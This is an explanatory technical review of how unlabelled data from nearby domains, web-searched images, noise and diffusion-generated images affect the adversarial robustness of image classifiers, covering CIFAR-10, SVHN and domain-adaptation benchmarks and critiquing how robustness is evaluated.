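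No method is safe for all three domains. The first domain differs so little from the cats that pulling its inputs onto the boundary removes most of the useful signal. To avoid such data for CIFAR-10, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise images outside the dataset's ten classes and kept the million it was most confident were outside them. In the third domain, the only coordinate that varies strongly is one a robust classifier should ignore, so both methods that search there for useful features fail.

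A subspace learned from one of these domains is the line along μ̃, so it gives the same errors as the cluster method. A subspace learned from all three together consists of the first three coordinates, and the robust error is 3.3% again. The subspace method can therefore work with sources that are individually misleading, as long as together they cover the directions that the target needs. However, it requires several domains, while the other methods can work with one.

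In practice, the labelled examples limit the damage, because users of the cluster method or Lee and colleagues' method can reduce the weight on the unlabelled inputs, to zero if necessary. Choosing that weight by ordinary accuracy could still leave the classifier vulnerable to attack. In the worst case for Lee and colleagues' method, the ordinary error is only 2.2%, but an attack raises it to 35%.

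## Does out-of-domain unlabelled data make image classifiers more robust?

In 2021, Deng and colleagues added pseudo-labelled images from a web search to CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy rose by about three percentage points. Their experiments tested whether a nearby domain can supply useful pseudo-labels, but not the theorem on shared supports.

### Half a million pictures from a search engine

Deng and colleagues wrote 50 search phrases for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes and downloaded about 1,000 images per phrase from Bing. The animal phrases included breeds, colours or typical adjectives, as in "Scottish Fold cat", and the vehicle phrases included brands and types, as in "Tanker ship". They shrank every image to CIFAR-10's size of 32 by 32 pixels and called the collection Cheap-10.

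An ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned 68% of these pictures to the class whose search phrase was used to find them. The other 32% include both the network's mistakes and search results that don't match the phrase. Cheap-10 is therefore a different domain from CIFAR-10, but its classes are the same by design. The pictures count as unlabelled only because training ignores the search phrases.

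The first network supplied the pseudo-labels. Deng and colleagues then trained a final network on both collections, taking half of each batch from CIFAR-10 and half from Cheap-10. They used the TRADES loss, which for an image x with label or pseudo-label y is

−log p(y|x) + β · (largest divergence between p(·|x) and p(·|x′)),

where p gives the network's predicted probabilities and x′ ranges over all allowed changes to x. The first term rewards the right label. The second penalises the change that alters the predictions most, and β sets the balance between the two. A wrong pseudo-label misleads only the first term, because the second doesn't use labels.

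With an attack radius of 8/255, the final network correctly classified 58.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images under attack. Deng and colleagues cite 55.4% for TRADES without extra images and 57.4% for adversarial pre-training, which first trains a network on another labelled dataset to resist attacks.

Images from a closer domain had worked better. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues reached 62.5% with 500,000 pseudo-labelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection that CIFAR-10's images came from. Deng and colleagues reused their code and the same type of network, a Wide ResNet 28-10, but Cheap-10 gave about half the gain of a similar number of closer images. The comparison is informal because the two experiments were not designed to differ only in the source of the images.

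### What the attack leaves untested

All these figures depend on the attack. Deng and colleagues used PGD with 40 gradient steps and five restarts. Of the settings they tried, 40 steps gave the lowest robust accuracy. Each step moves a pixel by up to 0.01, so the attack can reach the limit of 0.031 in four steps and use the rest to search for a more effective change within the limit.

Running PGD for more steps may still miss changes that another attack would find. PGD follows the gradient of one loss function, and a network can be vulnerable where that gradient is uninformative. AutoAttack also tries other loss functions and includes a random search that needs no gradients. Lee and colleagues' method lost more than half of its gain over TRADES when tested with AutoAttack instead of PGD, and the gain from Cheap-10 could shrink too.

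The experiment also covers only small changes to individual pixels. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that even the best networks of their time were vulnerable to shifted and rotated images.

### Adding noise to house numbers

Deng and colleagues varied the distance between domains more systematically on SVHN. Like Carmon and colleagues, they used SVHN's training images with labels and its extra images without labels. A network trained normally on the labelled images classified 98.4% of the extra images correctly, compared with 96.8% of the test images, so the two sets were very similar to begin with. They then added random Gaussian noise to the extra images at four strengths.

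With an attack radius of 4/255, the extra images improved robust accuracy, but the gain shrank as the noise grew. This agrees with the general idea that closer domains help more. However, it doesn't test the effect of the relative mean shift, the quantity in the theorem on nearby domains, because the added noise averages zero and so leaves the class means unchanged, apart from any effect of clipping pixel values.

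In the two-Gaussian model, more data can make up for this kind of noise, but not for a mean that points the wrong way. An experiment on the relative mean shift would have to change what the classes look like, for example by replacing photographed digits with handwritten ones.

### Certificates that don't depend on an attack

The team also measured certified robustness, which gives a guarantee against every change up to a certain overall length. During training, they replaced the worst-case change in the loss with random noise of standard deviation 0.25. At test time, the classifier predicts the class that most noisy copies of an image receive. If at least a fraction p of all possible noisy copies would receive that class, no change shorter than

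0.25 · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the prediction. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For p = 90%, the guaranteed radius is 0.32.

Deng and colleagues estimated p from 10,000 noisy copies per image, with 99.9% confidence. Adding Cheap-10 to CIFAR-10 consistently increased the share of test images with a certificate. The extra SVHN images did the same for SVHN, with noise of standard deviation 0.15.

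A better attack could not remove the gain in these results, but they concern smaller changes. Even if all 10,000 copies agree, the certified radius is only about 0.80, whereas changing every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a total length of 1.74. This procedure can therefore certify robustness only up to about 3.7/255 per coordinate.

### No test of a shared support

The extra images entered training through their pseudo-labels, and neither the networks nor the certificates used a list of useful features. Nobody measured whether the same features separated the classes in both domains. Since Cheap-10 has the same classes as CIFAR-10, the experiment couldn't show whether any benefit came from shared features or from similar class means.

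Deng and colleagues also kept all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, whereas the support theorem is about learning from few labels once the useful coordinates are known. A real test of the theorem could use a fixed network to turn pictures into features, find without labels the features that separate dog breeds, and train a cat classifier on those features alone. It would also need to compare this classifier with one whose features were selected using the same labelled cat pictures.

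### Could noise do the same job?

Extra inputs might help even if they contain no information about the classes. Paknezhad and colleagues tested this with a method that uses no pseudo-labels. For each input, labelled or not, they generated nearby points and penalised the network if its predictions changed quickly between them. They trained the network to predict particular classes only for the labelled images, so the unlabelled inputs only added more points at which the penalty applied.

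They made their unlabelled inputs by adding Gaussian noise to labelled images. The noise in each coordinate had a standard deviation of three times the average distance between two images. Taken literally, this puts a noisy copy about 166 times as far from its original as two typical CIFAR-10 images are from each other. Even if they meant the total length of the noise, it would still be three times the distance between two typical images.

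In the main comparison, Paknezhad and colleagues trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 labelled CIFAR-10 images per class, with one unlabelled input for each labelled one. The unlabelled inputs were either noisy copies, images from 80 Million Tiny Images or synthesised images. The networks trained with noisy copies were only slightly less robust than the others, so for this method most of the benefit of real images doesn't depend on what they show.

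Other experiments by the same team suggest that noisy inputs have some effect of their own. With a stronger smoothing penalty, noisy inputs raised the average distance from a CIFAR-10 image to the decision boundary from 3.6% to 4.0% of the image's length. Adding noise inside the network's layers instead raised it to 4.4%. Ordinary accuracy fell slightly, from 88.0% to 87.8% with noisy inputs and 87.2% with noisy layers.

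Noise would probably not have worked as well as Cheap-10. A smoothing penalty needs only locations, but pseudo-labelling is also meant to learn from the content of the images. In the two-Gaussian model, inputs that are pure noise add nothing to the average that a pseudo-label learner uses. In the SVHN experiment, the gain shrank as noise obscured the digits, which would be less expected if the extra images only helped with smoothing.

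The evaluation by Paknezhad and colleagues has its own weaknesses. They attacked only the images that a network had classified correctly, so an inaccurate network could still score well. One of their two attacks, FGSM, takes a single gradient step and can greatly overstate robustness. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 80% under FGSM but 2.3% under PGD.

The missing experiment is to repeat Deng and colleagues' pseudo-labelling procedure with noise in place of Cheap-10, and then with real pictures of unrelated things. Work by Lee and colleagues suggests that unrelated pictures would account for part of the gain, but their method doesn't use pseudo-labels.

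### From collected images to generated ones

Later work has raised robust accuracy well above these figures, largely with generated images. A diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures, can produce training images in any quantity. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) starts from a recipe that trains on such images. With this recipe, a Wide ResNet 28-10 reaches 67.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Using the diffusion model's internal representations as an additional training signal raises robust accuracy to 67.9% and ordinary accuracy from 92.4% to 93.2%.

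Deng and colleagues reached 58.8% with the same type of network under a weaker attack, so the improvement since 2021 is at least nine points. The amount of extra data has also grown, with the 2026 experiments using up to 50 million generated images, a thousand times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. The new training signal also helps on ImageNet, where the team starts from networks pretrained on unlabelled images.

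*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* summarises earlier scaling experiments in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grew with the size of both the network and the dataset. The best network in those experiments reached about 74% in 2024. The trend levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images also fool people.

Generated images can help even when the generator has learned from the same labelled images as the classifier, which may seem odd because they wouldn't help in the two-Gaussian model. Suppose a generator estimates each class mean by averaging and then produces unlimited examples around its estimates. A classifier that averages those examples recovers the generator's estimates, including their errors, so it does no better than one that averages the original data.

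To help, the generator has to contribute something that the classifier's own training lacks. If it encoded which 100 of 10,000 coordinates separate the classes, its examples would show no class difference in the other 9,900, and training on them would give the same benefit as knowing the support. A diffusion model's built-in assumptions about images may help in a similar way, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures alone.

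Research on generated images also comes closest to measuring how the distance between domains affects the gain in robustness. Researchers usually measure the quality of these images with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the means and covariances of the features that a fixed network computes from real and generated images. A low FID means that the two domains are close in those features. In the scaling experiments, low-quality images limited the benefit of adding more data, and better images made training more efficient.

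This is what we would expect if closeness matters, but FID only partly indicates how useful pseudo-labels are, because it compares all the images at once and ignores their classes. A generator that produced perfect pictures but swapped the labels of cats and dogs would still have an excellent FID. The relative mean shift compares the domains class by class, but without labels it also doesn't identify which class is which.

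### Robustness on the unlabelled domain

In a related problem, the classifier must be robust on the unlabelled domain instead of the labelled one. For instance, someone might have labelled drawings but need to classify photographs. This is ordinary domain adaptation with an adversary added, and the unlabelled inputs are no longer optional.

Wang, Hazimeh and colleagues (2024), in *DART*, prove a bound for two classes:

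robust error on the unlabelled domain ≤ ordinary error on the labelled examples + D + 2J + a sampling term.

D measures how well pairs of classifiers can tell the domains apart. It is twice the largest difference, over all pairs, between how often the two classifiers disagree in one domain and how often they disagree in the other. J is the smallest total error that one classifier can achieve on the two domains. The bound uses altered versions of the unlabelled inputs, chosen within the adversary's limit to make D + 2J as large as possible. The sampling term shrinks as the number of examples grows.

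The bound can be far too high, even when the domains are identical. In the earlier example, with d = 10,000, every entry of μ equal to 1, σ = 6 and ε = 0.5, an adversary can halve the distance between the class means. Two parallel boundaries, one on each side of the midpoint, can then disagree about nearly all altered inputs and almost no unaltered ones. D is therefore close to 2 and the bound exceeds 1, but a classifier with weights along μ has a robust error below one in a trillion.

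Wang and colleagues use the bound mainly to design a training method called DART. It trains on the labelled images and on altered images from the unlabelled domain. The adversary chooses the alterations to make the domains look different and to make the classifier's predictions differ from the pseudo-labels. The pseudo-labels come from a separate copy of the network, which the method replaces whenever the current network does better on a validation set.

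The team tested every pairing of domains in four benchmarks. One contains five collections of digits. Office-Home contains everyday objects in four styles, from clip art to photographs, and PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. VisDA pairs computer-generated images with real ones. The table gives average accuracy on the unlabelled domain under AutoAttack with a radius of 2/255. The DART column gives results for the version that leaves the labelled images unaltered.

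| Benchmark | No defence | TRADES, labelled domain only | TRADES, pseudo-labelled domain | DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 53.4% | 62.0% | 69.4% | 74.4% |
| Office-Home | 0.4% | 30.1% | 40.6% | 39.6% |
| PACS | 3.6% | 45.9% | 71.1% | 72.6% |
| VisDA | 0.0% | 28.9% | 69.1% | 71.3% |

Robustness learned on one domain carries over only partly to another. Pseudo-labelling images from the domain where the classifier will be used adds 7 to 40 points, and DART's further changes add at most 5. On Office-Home, this version of DART does slightly worse than plain pseudo-labelling, although a version that also alters the labelled images reaches 41.6%. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier work on robust domain adaptation left out the pseudo-labelling baselines.

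DART's robustness depends heavily on the quality of its pseudo-labels. With labelled SVHN house numbers and unlabelled MNIST digits, it reached 98.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 85.1% when it kept the first set of pseudo-labels throughout training. DART also relies on some labels from the second domain. The validation set used to decide when to update the pseudo-labels contained a fifth of that domain's images, or a tenth for VisDA, and the team used its labels to tune every method.

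In *Unsupervised Robust Domain Adaptation*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2025) argue that adapting to a new domain and training against attacks at the same time is risky. If a network has to give altered and unaltered images the same class before it has learned the right classes, it can reinforce its own mistakes. They therefore first train a network, the teacher, with ordinary domain adaptation and then freeze it. A second network learns to reproduce the teacher's predictions on both unaltered and altered images.

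Their bound follows from a simple observation. If the second network is wrong about an altered image, either it disagrees with the teacher's prediction for the original or the teacher is wrong too. The same applies to unaltered images, so

robust error + ordinary error ≤ disagreement under attack + disagreement without attack + 2 × the teacher's error.

Training without labels can reduce both disagreements, but not the teacher's error. On Office-31, a collection of images of office objects from three sources, one teacher had an ordinary error of 11.8%. The bound on the sum of the second network's two errors can't fall below twice this teacher's error, or 23.6%. The second network's measured errors were 12.0% without an attack and 12.6% with one, a total of 24.6%.

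I don't think these figures show that the network is nearly as accurate under attack as without one. Huang and colleagues allowed changes of up to 0.1, yet their undefended networks still classified about 35% of Office-Home images correctly. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, PGD with a limit of 2/255, or about 0.008, reduced an undefended network's accuracy to 1.5%. The networks and settings differ, but a much larger limit should make an attack more damaging.

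Some of the results also can't be true robust accuracies. With labelled pictures from Amazon and unlabelled ones from a webcam, the second network scored 94.1% on unaltered images and 94.7% under attack. True robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unaltered images, because the adversary may leave an image unchanged. The attack must therefore have missed changes that would have fooled the network, or even turned some wrong predictions into right ones. Huang and colleagues also ran PGD and AutoAttack on Office-31, but the figures above come from a simpler attack that takes repeated gradient steps, each half the size of the maximum permitted change.
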